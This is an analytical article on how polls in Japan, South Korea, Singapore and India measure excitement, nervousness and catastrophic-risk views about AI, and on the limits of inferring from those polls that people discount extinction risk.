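# Public opinion polls on AI benefits and catastrophic risk in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

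## What the polls ask and what is claimed from them

Since the late 2010s, polling firms, governments, universities and technology companies have asked people in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India what they expect from artificial intelligence (AI), how they feel about it and what they fear from it, mostly in surveys that cover many countries. The usual questions are whether AI products make people excited or nervous, whether AI will destroy jobs, and whom people trust to regulate it. A few surveys also cover catastrophic risk, which means harm on the scale of a whole society or the world. These questions are usually about loss of human control over AI, biological weapons made with AI's help, or human extinction caused by AI.

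On everyday questions about AI, several Asian countries are much more positive than the West. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) found that majorities in most of the Asian publics it surveyed called AI good for society. Ipsos' *Friend and foe?* (2024) described Asia as the region most excited about a future with AI, and the Ipsos AI Monitor (2026) found 79% of Indians and 74% of South Koreans excited. Gallup's results from 37 countries, presented in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), showed more optimism than concern overall but high levels of worry in Western countries. Gallup called this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, as reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love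 It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

Figures like these measure excitement about AI products people already use, and that excitement can coexist with a good deal of unease. In the same Ipsos survey, 63% of Indians said AI made them nervous. Some readers conclude from such figures that Asian publics do not take extinction risk seriously. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would hardly be excited about it, so the figures give that conclusion some support, but only a limited amount.

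Views also differ within Asia. Singaporeans in that survey were about as nervous as excited, and the Japanese were low on both. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* treats the country as an exception that needs explaining. Southeast Asia as a whole also departs from the optimism pattern in the World Risk Poll, a large survey for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. Roupakia, in *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, notes that people there were less likely than the world average to expect AI to mostly help. Some of the best-known statements of the optimism pattern also share a source, so their agreement confirms less than it seems to. The global comparison in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read yearbook, uses the Ipsos AI Monitor, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's chart of Asian countries combines earlier editions of the AI Index and the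 AI Monitor.

### Three meanings of "discounting"

The claim that a public discounts extinction risk could mean that people think extinction is unlikely, give it low priority, or seldom think about it. Evidence for one of these does little to support the others.

Claims about how likely people think human extinction from AI is should rest on a poll question about likelihood. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) put such a question to 5,098 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. Some 19% said AI was likely to lead to the extinction of the human race, 54% said it was unlikely, 18% said neither and 9% did not know. A claim that Indians or South Koreans find extinction improbable requires similar data from India or South Korea. A contrast with the West also requires a Western baseline, and in the British poll a majority already answered "unlikely". Numerical estimates would be better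 still, because someone who puts the chance at 5% will probably answer "unlikely", yet many people would find a 5% chance of extinction alarming.

A claim that the public considers a risk a priority needs a poll that compares it with other problems, preferably one that forces a choice. The UK government's 2023 poll asked people whether they agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without ranking it against anything else, so a high figure shows only that they approve of the goal. In 2026 the British research firm Public First asked people for their top concerns over the next five years, but the option it offered was AI development as a whole, not extinction risk. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that only 9–16% of people in each Western country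 picked robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, against 53–65% for nuclear war. That question ranks causes by likelihood and doesn't measure how much effort people want their governments to devote to any of them.

An issue's salience is how readily it comes to mind, and the best test is an open question that does not mention the risk. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a German survey in which Kieslich and colleagues asked almost 15,000 adults which AI issues had recently concerned them most. Respondents could answer in their own words or say that nothing had. Among the ethical concerns they volunteered, the most common was whether anyone can control AI. Another approach is to ask how much people worry about AI in daily life. Low salience need not reflect disbelief. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach,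 Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings fail to mobilise people partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. The paper is about political mobilisation, so it suggests why people who believe in the risk might not dwell on it, but does not measure how many do.

American polls show how much answers can differ within one country. In a 2023 survey by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, summarised by Dreksler and colleagues, 50% of about a thousand registered voters were very or extremely concerned about AI causing human extinction. In a Public First poll the same year, only 28% of Americans saw a real risk of AI causing a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years, the lowest share for any risk on the list. The samples and wording differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Read alone,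 though, the first would suggest that Americans are alarmed, and the second might suggest that they are complacent. The word "concerned" is part of the problem because, as Dreksler and colleagues point out, such questions rarely make clear whether people should consider how likely the event is or only how bad it would be.

To infer from people's optimism about AI that they don't fear catastrophe, a poll must also put both questions to the same people. A country can have a high average for excitement and a low average for fear of extinction without the excited individuals being the unafraid ones. Country averages also capture little of the variation in opinion. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey on job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries, including Japan and South Korea. Differences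 between countries accounted for about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

### Some polling terms

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, for instance because a computer draws telephone numbers or addresses at random. An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. The pollster draws respondents from the pool until it fills quotas, such as a set number of women under 35. Panels are cheap and fast, but they leave out people who are offline or would never join one.

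Survey mode is how people are asked the questions, whether face to face, by telephone or online. One survey may use more than one mode. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), interviewers spoke to people by telephone in Japan and South Korea and face to face in India.

Weighting corrects a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. If young adults are 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each young respondent counts double. This works as long as the young people who answered resemble those who did not. Weighting cannot make a sample of Indian internet users represent all Indians if going online itself changes what people think of AI.

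The margin of error is how far a poll result may differ from the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way. For the difference between two countries with 1,000 people each, it is over 4 points, so a 3-point gap between Japan and Singapore may be due to chance. The formula assumes random selection and does not cover errors from a skewed panel or a badly translated question, either of which can matter more than chance in cross-national polls.

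A net score is the share giving the favourable answer minus the share giving the unfavourable one. Net scores make results easy to rank but leave out information. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 14% of adults saw more benefits than risks in AI and 28% saw more risks than benefits. The net score of −14 suggests pessimism but leaves out the largest group, the 43% who thought risks and benefits were equal. Net scores also have larger margins of error than the shares used to calculate them. In a poll of 1,000 people who split 50% to 40%, the net score of +10 has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

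### Which surveys cover which countries

The surveys differ in who pays for them, which can affect the questions. Google commissioned one of the surveys that cover all four countries, in which Ipsos (2026) asked about exciting uses of AI and the choice between innovation and regulation. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG worked with the University of Melbourne on another, which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* just before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its questions were mainly about safety, but some covered which uses of AI people found most useful and whether the risks outweigh the benefits. Zhang and Johnson describe Public First's 2026 poll in *AI becomes a top global concern*. A dash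 in the table marks a detail missing from a poll's summaries.

| Survey | Sponsor | Fieldwork | Mode | Covers, of the four | Asks about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2019 and 2021 | Telephone and face to face | All four | No; asks whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | UK government | 9–13 October 2023 | Online | Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Yes: extinction, loss of control, biological weapons |
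| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | Online | All four | No |
| Global Attitudes Survey | Pew Research Center | 8 January to 26 April 2025 | Telephone; face to face in India | India, Japan, South Korea | No |
| AI Monitor | Ipsos | Yearly; 21 March to 4 April in 2025 | Online, with some face-to-face interviews in India | All four | No |
| Our Life with AI | Google | 22 September to 10 October 2025 | Online | All four | – |
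| Public First poll | Public First | 2026 | – | India, Japan, Singapore | Yes: loss of control |

Pew's 2025 survey did not cover Singapore. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on Pew's next survey, which covered 37 countries, including Singapore, Japan and South Korea, but its new findings concern jobs and inequality. The gaps in the table's last column matter more. Only two polls in the table are known to have asked about catastrophic risk. The UK government's poll left out India and Public First's left out South Korea, so only one covered each of the two countries with the strongest reputation for enthusiasm about AI. South Koreans answered in October 2023 and Indians in 2026, to different questions, and AI changed rapidly in between. Both polls covered Japan and Singapore, where enthusiasm is weaker.

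### A literature about Americans and Britons

In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues published the widest overview of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They concentrate on North America and Europe, especially the United States and the United Kingdom, and warn against applying their findings to other regions. They call the Global South, which includes India, "starkly underrepresented" in surveys on AI.

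Researchers at Purdue University, with colleagues at three other American universities, built AI SHARE, a database introduced alongside the review. It holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The overwhelming majority of the studies aimed to describe American adults as a whole. This is partly because the team collected only questions in English, so it would have missed a poll published only in Japanese or Korean. The database therefore gives a fair picture of what an English-speaking reader can find.

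The studies in this collection mostly used cheap methods. Of the 175 with a known mode, 91% ran online. Among the 112 whose sampling the team could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or other adjustments, and 43% recruited people online without any adjustment. Academic papers supplied 174 of the 189 surveys of the general public, so these proportions are less informative about surveys by firms such as Pew or Ipsos. Across the collection, 88% of the questions are about what people know or believe, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel, which makes it poorly suited to showing what people worry about from day to day. In a later summary, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) add that small changes in terminology or time horizon can produce very different answers, and that few surveys repeat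 the same questions over the years.

Few poll questions are about extinction. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a separate database, sorts 1,785 questions from 50 countries by topic. General feelings about AI account for 161 questions in 37 countries, and the balance of risks and benefits for another 124. The four groups on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control contain 33 questions in total, and none covers more than ten countries. English-language guides to the polls have even less on Asia. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that its author last updated in January 2024 and does not present as exhaustive, has one entry under Asian surveys, a Kyodo News poll from Japan about regulating the development of AI bots.

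## Online polls on excitement and nervousness about AI products

Much of the evidence that Indians and South Koreans are enthusiastic about AI comes from the AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, which included "products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", the same sentence ending in "nervous", and a statement that such products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". The first three columns of figures below give the share who agreed with each of these. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share who agreed with both the "excited" and "nervous" statements.

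| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Both excited and nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 80% | 42–63% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 67% | 14–40% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 68% | 19–58% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 50% | 0–31% |

Excitement and nervousness were separate questions, so one person could agree with both statements. In India the two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of the sample agreed with both. At most 63% did, since that is the smaller of the two shares. In Japan the shares add up to only 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. Across all 32 countries, about as many people were excited as nervous, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that these were often the same people.

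By the same arithmetic, at most 37% of the sample in India were excited without being nervous, because everyone else said AI made them nervous. In South Korea, the share was between 34% and 60%.

Ipsos's autumn 2025 survey for Google asked about excitement and concern in one question. About 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries chose among four answers: excited about AI's possibilities, mostly excited but somewhat concerned about the risks, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, or concerned. Excitement without any concern was the choice of 31% of Indians, 19% of South Koreans, 11% of Singaporeans and 10% of Japanese. Most people in each country chose one of the two mixed answers, including 74% in both South Korea and Singapore.

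### Four national patterns

Indian respondents were both highly excited and highly nervous about AI products. Ipsos found that 67% of Australians were nervous, only slightly more than in India, but just 36% were excited, so the main difference is that Indians are more excited. Ipsos' Indian branch summed up the results as excitement outpacing anxiety, which is true of the two percentages but barely describes the people who reported both feelings. The Indian sample came from the most affluent part of the online population.

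South Koreans were nearly as excited as Indians and much less nervous, so they came closest of the four publics to plain enthusiasm, at least for AI products. Among Singaporeans, 61% were excited and 58% were nervous, but 68% thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, so some of the nervous respondents must have thought so too. The Japanese were the least excited and the least nervous of the four, so they seem more detached than alarmed.

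Google's survey supports this reading of Japan. Only 46% of Japanese respondents had used an AI tool in the previous twelve months, the lowest share in the 21 countries, compared with 72% in Singapore and South Korea and 86% in India. Among the Japanese, 32% thought AI was having no impact on the way people work, compared with an average of 13%. As Ipsos also found, 72% of them expected society as a whole to benefit from AI, but only 52% expected people like themselves to benefit. The gap was much smaller in the other three countries.

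The countries rank in the same order on the four-way question in Google's survey as in the AI Monitor. The two answers that put excitement first total 69% in India, 65% in South Korea, 56% in Singapore and 44% in Japan. Japan's figure is close to Britain's 45% and well above the 33% in the United States. Ipsos, which uses credibility intervals instead of margins of error for polls without random selection, gives each country an interval of plus or minus 5.3 points after allowing for weighting. By the usual formula, a gap between two countries must exceed about 7.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. South Korea's lead over Singapore and Singapore's lead over Japan are larger than that, but India's lead over South Korea is not.

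The four countries' ranking on fear is less consistent across polls. Respondents to Google's survey could also choose up to three emotions to describe how they felt about AI in five years' time. Only 9% of Indians chose "scared", compared with 17% of Singaporeans, 23% of Japanese and 24% of South Koreans. But in the AI Monitor, Indians were the most nervous of the four. Part of the difference may be that "scared" is a stronger word than "nervous". The limit of three also makes people leave out some feelings, so an Indian who chose "interested", "happy" and "excited" could not also report a milder worry.

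The same survey asked people to rate eight concerns about AI from 1 to 10, including criminal use, privacy, job losses and weaker critical thinking. Singapore had the highest average of the four countries on every concern, which fits its nervousness in the AI Monitor. India's averages were all between 6.47 and 6.80. Its 6.69 for criminal use was the lowest of the 21 countries, and the United States had the highest at 8.15. It is hard to tell from these answers whether Indians are unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI, so a claim either way should specify the survey question it is based on.

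Even excitement depends on how the question is asked. When people picked emotions from the list, 35% of the Japanese chose "excited" but only 11% of South Koreans did, whereas in the AI Monitor South Koreans were more excited than the Japanese. South Koreans were more likely to say they were interested (54%) or hopeful (38%). Translation may explain some of this, since 4% of Germans chose "excited", compared with 20% of the French and 25% of Poles.

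Ipsos asked how exciting people found particular uses of AI, showing each respondent about half of the list. In India, the share who were very or extremely excited varied little, from 50% for national defence to 64% for creating images, audio and video. It varied more in South Korea, where 46% were this excited about discovering medicines and 45% about medical diagnosis, but only 26% about AI companions. In Japan, it ranged from 11% for companions to 30% for creating images, audio and video. The Indian figures may reflect a general warmth towards AI, or a habit of choosing high answers, more than a judgement on each use.

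### Jobs and the economy

The AI Monitor also asks whether greater use of AI will make various things better or worse over the next three to five years. In India, 65% expected AI to improve the national economy. Only 14% of South Koreans expected it to improve the job market and 55% expected it to make the job market worse, although 74% were excited about AI products. Ipsos found worry about the wider job market in Singapore too. Indians were more positive about AI's effect on their own work than on the labour market as a whole.

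Google's survey has comparable questions for all four countries, and they produce a rather different picture.

| Answer in Google's survey | India | South Korea | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will change the economy for the better within five years | 54% | 68% | 57% | 57% |
| AI will change the economy for the worse within five years | 33% | 19% | 33% | 12% |
| AI at work will create jobs and help workers | 63% | 63% | 57% | 69% |
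| Most affected workers will adapt | 49% | 62% | 55% | 62% |

On these questions Japan is one of the more optimistic countries. Only Nigeria had a larger share who expected AI to create jobs, and no country had a smaller share who expected it to harm the economy than Japan, at 12%. In the United States, 47% expected harm to the economy and 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's phrase "AI pessimism" does not describe these Japanese answers well. A country's ranking on excitement is a weak guide to what its people expect AI to do to the economy.

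Indians were the most excited of the four publics, but many expected a difficult transition. Half thought most affected workers would be unable to adapt, and 31% expected to need a new role or industry within five years, about twice the average for all countries. Respondents also had to choose between protecting industries through regulation and advancing science and medicine through AI innovation. In India, 54% chose protection, the highest share in any country, while 70% of South Koreans and 67% of Japanese chose innovation. Indians' enthusiasm for AI evidently coexists with considerable support for restraint, at least where livelihoods are at stake.

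The South Korean results on jobs are hard to reconcile. In Google's survey, 63% said AI would "create new jobs and new ways of working, ultimately helping workers". About six months later, in the AI Monitor, 14% expected a better job market. Google's question allowed only two answers, so people who expected little change had to choose one of them. That cannot account for the whole gap, because 31% of South Koreans in the AI Monitor expected no change or had no opinion, and adding all of them to the optimists would still give only 45%.

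The wording probably matters more. Google's question used the word "ultimately", so people could choose the optimistic answer even if they expected several bad years before a recovery, and "new ways of working" is much easier to accept than a better job market. The alternative, that AI would eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, also combines several predictions. Opinion may also have worsened between the two polls, or the samples may have differed. The AI Monitor's question is the better measure of what South Koreans expect from the job market in the next few years, because it is specifically about the job market and offers "no change" as an answer. Google's question is closer to a measure of whether they expect a good outcome in the long run.

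### What other polling firms found

Ipsos ran both the AI Monitor and Google's survey online, so their agreement on who is most excited is weaker evidence than it would be if different firms had run them. For Google's survey outside the United States, Ipsos used its own panels, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web. If people who answer online surveys in India or South Korea are unusually keen on technology, both surveys probably have the same bias.

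The sponsors also have commercial interests. Ipsos runs the AI Monitor itself and uses the results to advise brands on selling AI products, and Google makes such products. These interests help explain the choice of questions, though they don't make the answers false. One question asked people to choose between "innovation" in science and medicine and the protection of industries. A choice between faster products and stronger safety rules might have produced different results. The detailed results are still valuable because they include unfavourable answers, such as the 67% of Americans who expected job losses.

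In December 2024, YouGov, another international polling firm, asked adults in 17 markets how they felt about AI's expanding role in everyday life over the next decade. Of the feelings YouGov reports, caution was the most common at 22%, followed by concern at 17%, optimism at 16% and excitement at 7%. Indians were the most likely to be excited, at 30%, and at least a quarter of them were optimistic. In Singapore, 27% felt cautious, one of the higher figures. The results match Ipsos's findings of enthusiasm in India and mixed feelings in Singapore, but the published summary gives no figures for Japan or South Korea.

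The YouGov percentages are lower than those of the AI Monitor, where 79% of Indians were excited. The AI Monitor asked people whether they agreed with a statement about excitement, while YouGov had them choose from a list that also offered optimism, caution and concern. People agree with such a statement more readily than they pick excitement from a list, so the gap does not mean that excitement more than doubled in fifteen months. YouGov's Indian sample represented city dwellers. The firm ran the poll through its own multi-country survey service, for which it names no outside sponsor.

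Morning Consult, an American company that sells data on consumer opinion, measures trust in particular AI brands. It asks people every day whether they trust a brand to do the right thing and publishes the results as net scores. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) puts ChatGPT's net trust as of April 2026 at 72.5 in India, 47.1 in South Korea and 21.0 in Japan. The average for the 28 countries in the comparison, which did not include Singapore, was 36.3. Although the firm and the question are different, the three countries rank in the same order as they do for excitement in the AI Monitor.

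Morning Consult singles out Japan as a country where AI use and trust have both risen quickly. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each increased their share of Japanese users by more than 15 percentage points, and four of the six fastest-growing brands in the country belonged to AI companies. But the increase started from a low level, and Japanese trust in ChatGPT was still about the same as in Italy and France and less than a third of the level in India. The Japanese public is still lukewarm about AI, though that may change in a year or two.

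Trust in ChatGPT also varies within countries. Laughlin found the largest difference between the sexes in South Korea, where net trust was 53.9 among men and 40.5 among women. Older people in most countries trusted ChatGPT least, but South Koreans aged 65 and over trusted it more than any younger group. These scores measure trust in a single well-known product, so they are a poor guide to opinions of AI in general. A person might trust ChatGPT to answer questions but distrust the companies racing to build more powerful AI.

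### Products and the near future

The AI Monitor's questions about excitement and nervousness cover products and services that use AI, which for most respondents probably means chatbots, search engines, translation and phone features. These questions mention no date or future technology. Its questions on jobs and the economy cover the next three to five years. Google's survey mostly covers current uses and the next five years, Morning Consult's ratings cover existing brands, and even YouGov's question about the coming decade concerns everyday life.

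The main exception is a set of questions about 2050 in Ipsos's survey for Google, including one about the destruction of humanity. On the polls' other questions, someone who feared a catastrophe in the 2040s could truthfully say that AI products were exciting and had more benefits than drawbacks.

Like excitement, nervousness is a poor measure of whether people fear a catastrophe. The AI Monitor's statement does not specify what people are nervous about, and the 63% of Indians who agreed with it may have been thinking of fraud, their children's schooling or their jobs rather than human extinction.

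## The World Risk Poll question on whether AI will help or harm

The World Risk Poll's question concerns a more distant future than those in the online polls, and its samples include people who never go online. Gallup runs the poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation as part of the Gallup World Poll, using probability samples of people aged 15 and over. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries in 2019 and 125,911 people in 121 countries in 2021. Both waves covered Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India.

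According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) methodology, the first wave had 3,377 respondents in India, 1,040 in Singapore, 1,012 in Japan and 1,007 in South Korea. Interviewers telephoned people in Japan and South Korea and visited homes in India and Singapore, a difference that can affect answers. In India they used eleven languages but left out the north-eastern states and remote islands, which have about 10% of the population. In Singapore they used only English and Chinese, and missed about 12% of residents because access to some condominiums was restricted.

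### The question and the possible answers

In 2021, interviewers first told respondents that "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" now exist and are often called artificial intelligence. They then asked whether AI would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country" over the next 20 years, and invited anyone without an opinion to say so.

The questionnaire in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) has six answer codes: mostly help, mostly harm, don't have an opinion, neither, don't know and refused. The last three are in brackets, which means interviewers did not read them out but recorded them if people volunteered them. The questionnaire has no code for "both equally".

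Some respondents wanted to know what these thinking machines were. Interviewers were to tell them to go by their own understanding of the issue, according to the script in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025). People could therefore answer with a factory robot, a phone assistant or a hostile AI from a film in mind.

The 2019 question was slightly different. It listed AI last, after genetically modified (GM) foods and nuclear power, and its description of AI lacked the words "on their own". Worldwide, 48% expected GM foods to mostly harm people, compared with 30% for AI and 29% for nuclear power (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019), so AI may have seemed fairly harmless next to GM foods.

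Among countries in both waves, the share of people who expected AI to mostly help fell from 40% to 39%, and the share who expected it to mostly harm fell from 30% to 28%. In North America, however, the share who picked neither side rose from about 12% to 33%. Opinion there may have become less settled, but the new wording and answer codes could also have made it easier to stay neutral, so small changes between the two waves are hard to interpret.

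Gallup has not repeated the question since. The official question lists for 2023 and 2025 omit both it and the question on self-driving cars, although the poll continued, with 143,459 interviews in 2025 according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). The AI results are therefore a baseline from before ChatGPT. The closest item in the later waves is an open question about the greatest risk to people's safety in daily life, but its answer categories include one for internet and technology risks and none for AI.

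### Optimism in East Asia, division in South Asia

The table shows the 2021 results. "Other answers" covers every response except "mostly help" and "mostly harm". The gap is the net score, and the ratio is the "mostly help" share divided by the "mostly harm" share.

| Country or region, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Other answers | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% | 15% | 55 | 4.7 |
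| Japan | 62% | 13% | 25% | 49 | 4.8 |
| East Asia | 57% | 13% | 30% | 44 | 4.4 |
| Southeast Asia, including Singapore | 33% | 27% | 40% | 6 | 1.2 |
| South Asia, including India | 31% | 36% | 33% | −5 | 0.9 |
| World | 39% | 28% | 33% | 11 | 1.4 |

South Korea had the widest gap of any country, which the Foundation announced under the headline *South Koreans most positive about impact of AI according to new research*. Japan came second, though South Korea's 6-point lead could be due to chance. The "other answers" came mostly from people who had no opinion or did not know, who made up 14% of respondents in South Korea and 20% in Japan. The rest, about 1% in South Korea and 5% in Japan, answered "neither" or refused to answer.

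Japan ranked second even though its people were the least excited of the four publics in the AI Monitor. People can expect AI to help their country over 20 years without being excited about AI products. In Google's survey, too, the Japanese were more confident that AI would benefit society than that it would benefit people like themselves.

The 2021 report gives country-level answers only for the ten countries with the widest gaps. Singapore and India are not among them, so their gaps were no wider than the 34 points in tenth-placed Iceland. Singapore has under 1% of Southeast Asia's population, so the regional average is no guide to Singaporean opinion. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*, by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, reports that in 2019 fewer than 25% expected mostly harm in Singapore, Japan and South Korea, compared with 47.7% in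 the United States and 51.8% in France.

The regional average is much more informative for India because it weights each country by its population. It comes from *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), a University of Oxford analysis of the 2019 wave.

| Region, 2019 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
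| East Asia | 59% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | 17% | 19% |

India has about three-quarters of South Asia's people, so a regional average of 31% means that at most about 42% of Indians expected AI to help. That maximum assumes that nobody in the region's other countries, such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, expected it to help, so the true figure was almost certainly lower. The regional average was 31% again in 2021, when the figures were 70% in South Korea and 62% in Japan. The Oxford paper's conclusion groups South Asia with East Asia as a region where people are much more likely to see AI as beneficial, but this is inconsistent with its own figures.

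This differs greatly from the AI Monitor result, in which 80% of Indian respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The two polls were five years apart and asked different questions, but their respondents also differed. Only 31% of South Asians in the 2021 World Risk Poll, and 19% of South Asian women, had used the internet in the previous 30 days. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without it. Indians who are offline may therefore be much less enthusiastic about AI than those who answer online polls.

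### What the help-to-harm ratio leaves out

Much of the publicity for the 2021 results used the ratio in the table. Visual Capitalist's *World Risk Poll*, a graphic which Lloyd's Register Foundation sponsored, gives China a ratio of 4.5, meaning that 4.5 people expected AI to mostly help for each one who expected it to mostly harm. The Foundation's *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023) uses the same graphic to place countries on a scale from most sceptical to most optimistic.

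The ratio leaves out everyone who did not choose help or harm. In Germany, 59% expected AI to mostly help and 20% expected it to mostly harm, a ratio of 3.0. In Iceland, the shares were 48% and 14%, a ratio of 3.4. Iceland therefore ranks as more optimistic, although Germans were 11 points more likely to expect AI to help. This is because 36% of Icelanders had no opinion or did not know, compared with 11% of Germans. A country where 4% expected help, 1% expected harm and 95% did not know would have a ratio of 4.0 and appear on the map as one of the most optimistic in the world.

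Among people who picked a side, 82% in South Korea and 83% in Japan chose "mostly help". This share equals *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio of "help" to "harm" answers. Japan's ratio is slightly higher because a smaller share of Japanese respondents expected harm, although a smaller share also expected help.

Ratios are also unstable when few people expect harm. If 14% of Japanese respondents had said "mostly harm" instead of 13%, Japan's ratio would have been 4.4. For a sample with the size and design Gallup used in South Korea in 2019, the 95% range around a ratio of 4.7 runs from about 3.8 to 5.7, so small sampling errors largely determine how the top countries rank by ratio.

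Finally, the ratio makes pessimism look milder than equally strong optimism. In East Africa, 22% expected mostly help and 51% mostly harm, a ratio of 0.4. If the shares were reversed, the ratio would be 2.3, much further from the neutral value of 1. Reporting the full set of answers avoids all these problems, and reporting the gap in percentage points avoids some of them.

### Self-driving cars

The 2021 poll also asked people to imagine that cars could drive themselves within the next few years and to say whether they would feel safe in one without a human driver. Worldwide, 27% would feel safe and 65% would not. In every country, more people would feel unsafe than safe. The 27% is a share of all respondents, though Visual Capitalist misreports it as a share of those who expected AI to mostly help.

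Denmark had the largest share of people who would feel safe in a driverless car, at 45%. The tenth-highest share was 38%, and none of the four Asian countries made the top ten. At most 38% of South Koreans would therefore have felt safe, while 70% expected AI to mostly help their country, so at least 32% expected AI to help but didn't say they would feel safe in a driverless car. This suggests that people can be optimistic about AI in general and still doubt its safety, at least when they can picture the danger.

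### Income, education and sex

In 2019, optimism about AI was almost the same in high-income countries, where 44% of people expected it to mostly help, as in low-income countries, where 45% did. In 2021, fear of harm was more common in poorer countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, expected AI to mostly cause harm.

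The Foundation infers that people's financial security affects their attitudes to AI. It may well do so, but these figures compare rich and poor countries, and the Foundation's figures for people who are struggling financially are about the theft of personal data. The Oxford analysis has more direct evidence on individuals because it sorts the 2019 answers by occupation. Among business and government executives, 47% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 35% of construction and manufacturing workers. Farmers and other agricultural workers were the least likely to expect harm, at 28%, but 17% of them did not know.

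Education and internet access seem to matter separately. In 2021, 34% of people with primary schooling or less expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access. People with more education were also more likely to feel safe in a self-driving car: 35% of those with post-secondary education would, compared with 25% of those with primary schooling or less.

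Women were less optimistic than men about AI but only slightly more likely to expect harm. Worldwide, 35% of women and 42% of men expected AI to mostly help, while 29% of women and 27% of men expected it to mostly harm. Most of the difference in optimism came from more women than men having no opinion. Roupakia reports a similar difference in Southeast Asia, where 30% of women and 36% of men expected AI to mostly help.

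Religion divided people more than sex did. Of those who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of those who said it was not. A difference of 17 points remained among people who had both internet access and post-secondary education. Only 17% of East Asians called religion important, which may account for some of the region's optimism. The Foundation also points to East Asian investment in AI, but the United States is a leading investor too, and 32% of people there expected help while 34% expected harm.

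### "Mostly help" and a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose a woman in Seoul thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years and a 90% chance that it will make life much better. If she takes "mostly" to mean the likelier outcome, she will answer "mostly help". She would give the same answer as long as she put the chance of catastrophe below 50%.

She might instead weigh each outcome by how good or bad it would be. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *B* the benefit if all goes well and *C* the loss if it does not. She will answer "mostly help" only if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). If she considers the catastrophe 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, she will answer "mostly harm" if *p* exceeds 1%.

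Someone who dismisses the risk and someone who puts it at 40% can therefore give the same answer. Most respondents probably gave their general impression of AI without making any such calculation. Interviewers did not ask why people answered as they did, how often they thought about AI's dangers, or what priority governments should give those dangers.

Few people in South Korea or Japan can have thought in 2021 that AI would probably devastate their country within 20 years, unless many who thought so gave no opinion. Anyone who expected this had good reason to say "mostly harm", and only 15% of South Koreans and 13% of Japanese gave that answer. Some may have feared a catastrophe after 2041, which the question did not cover.

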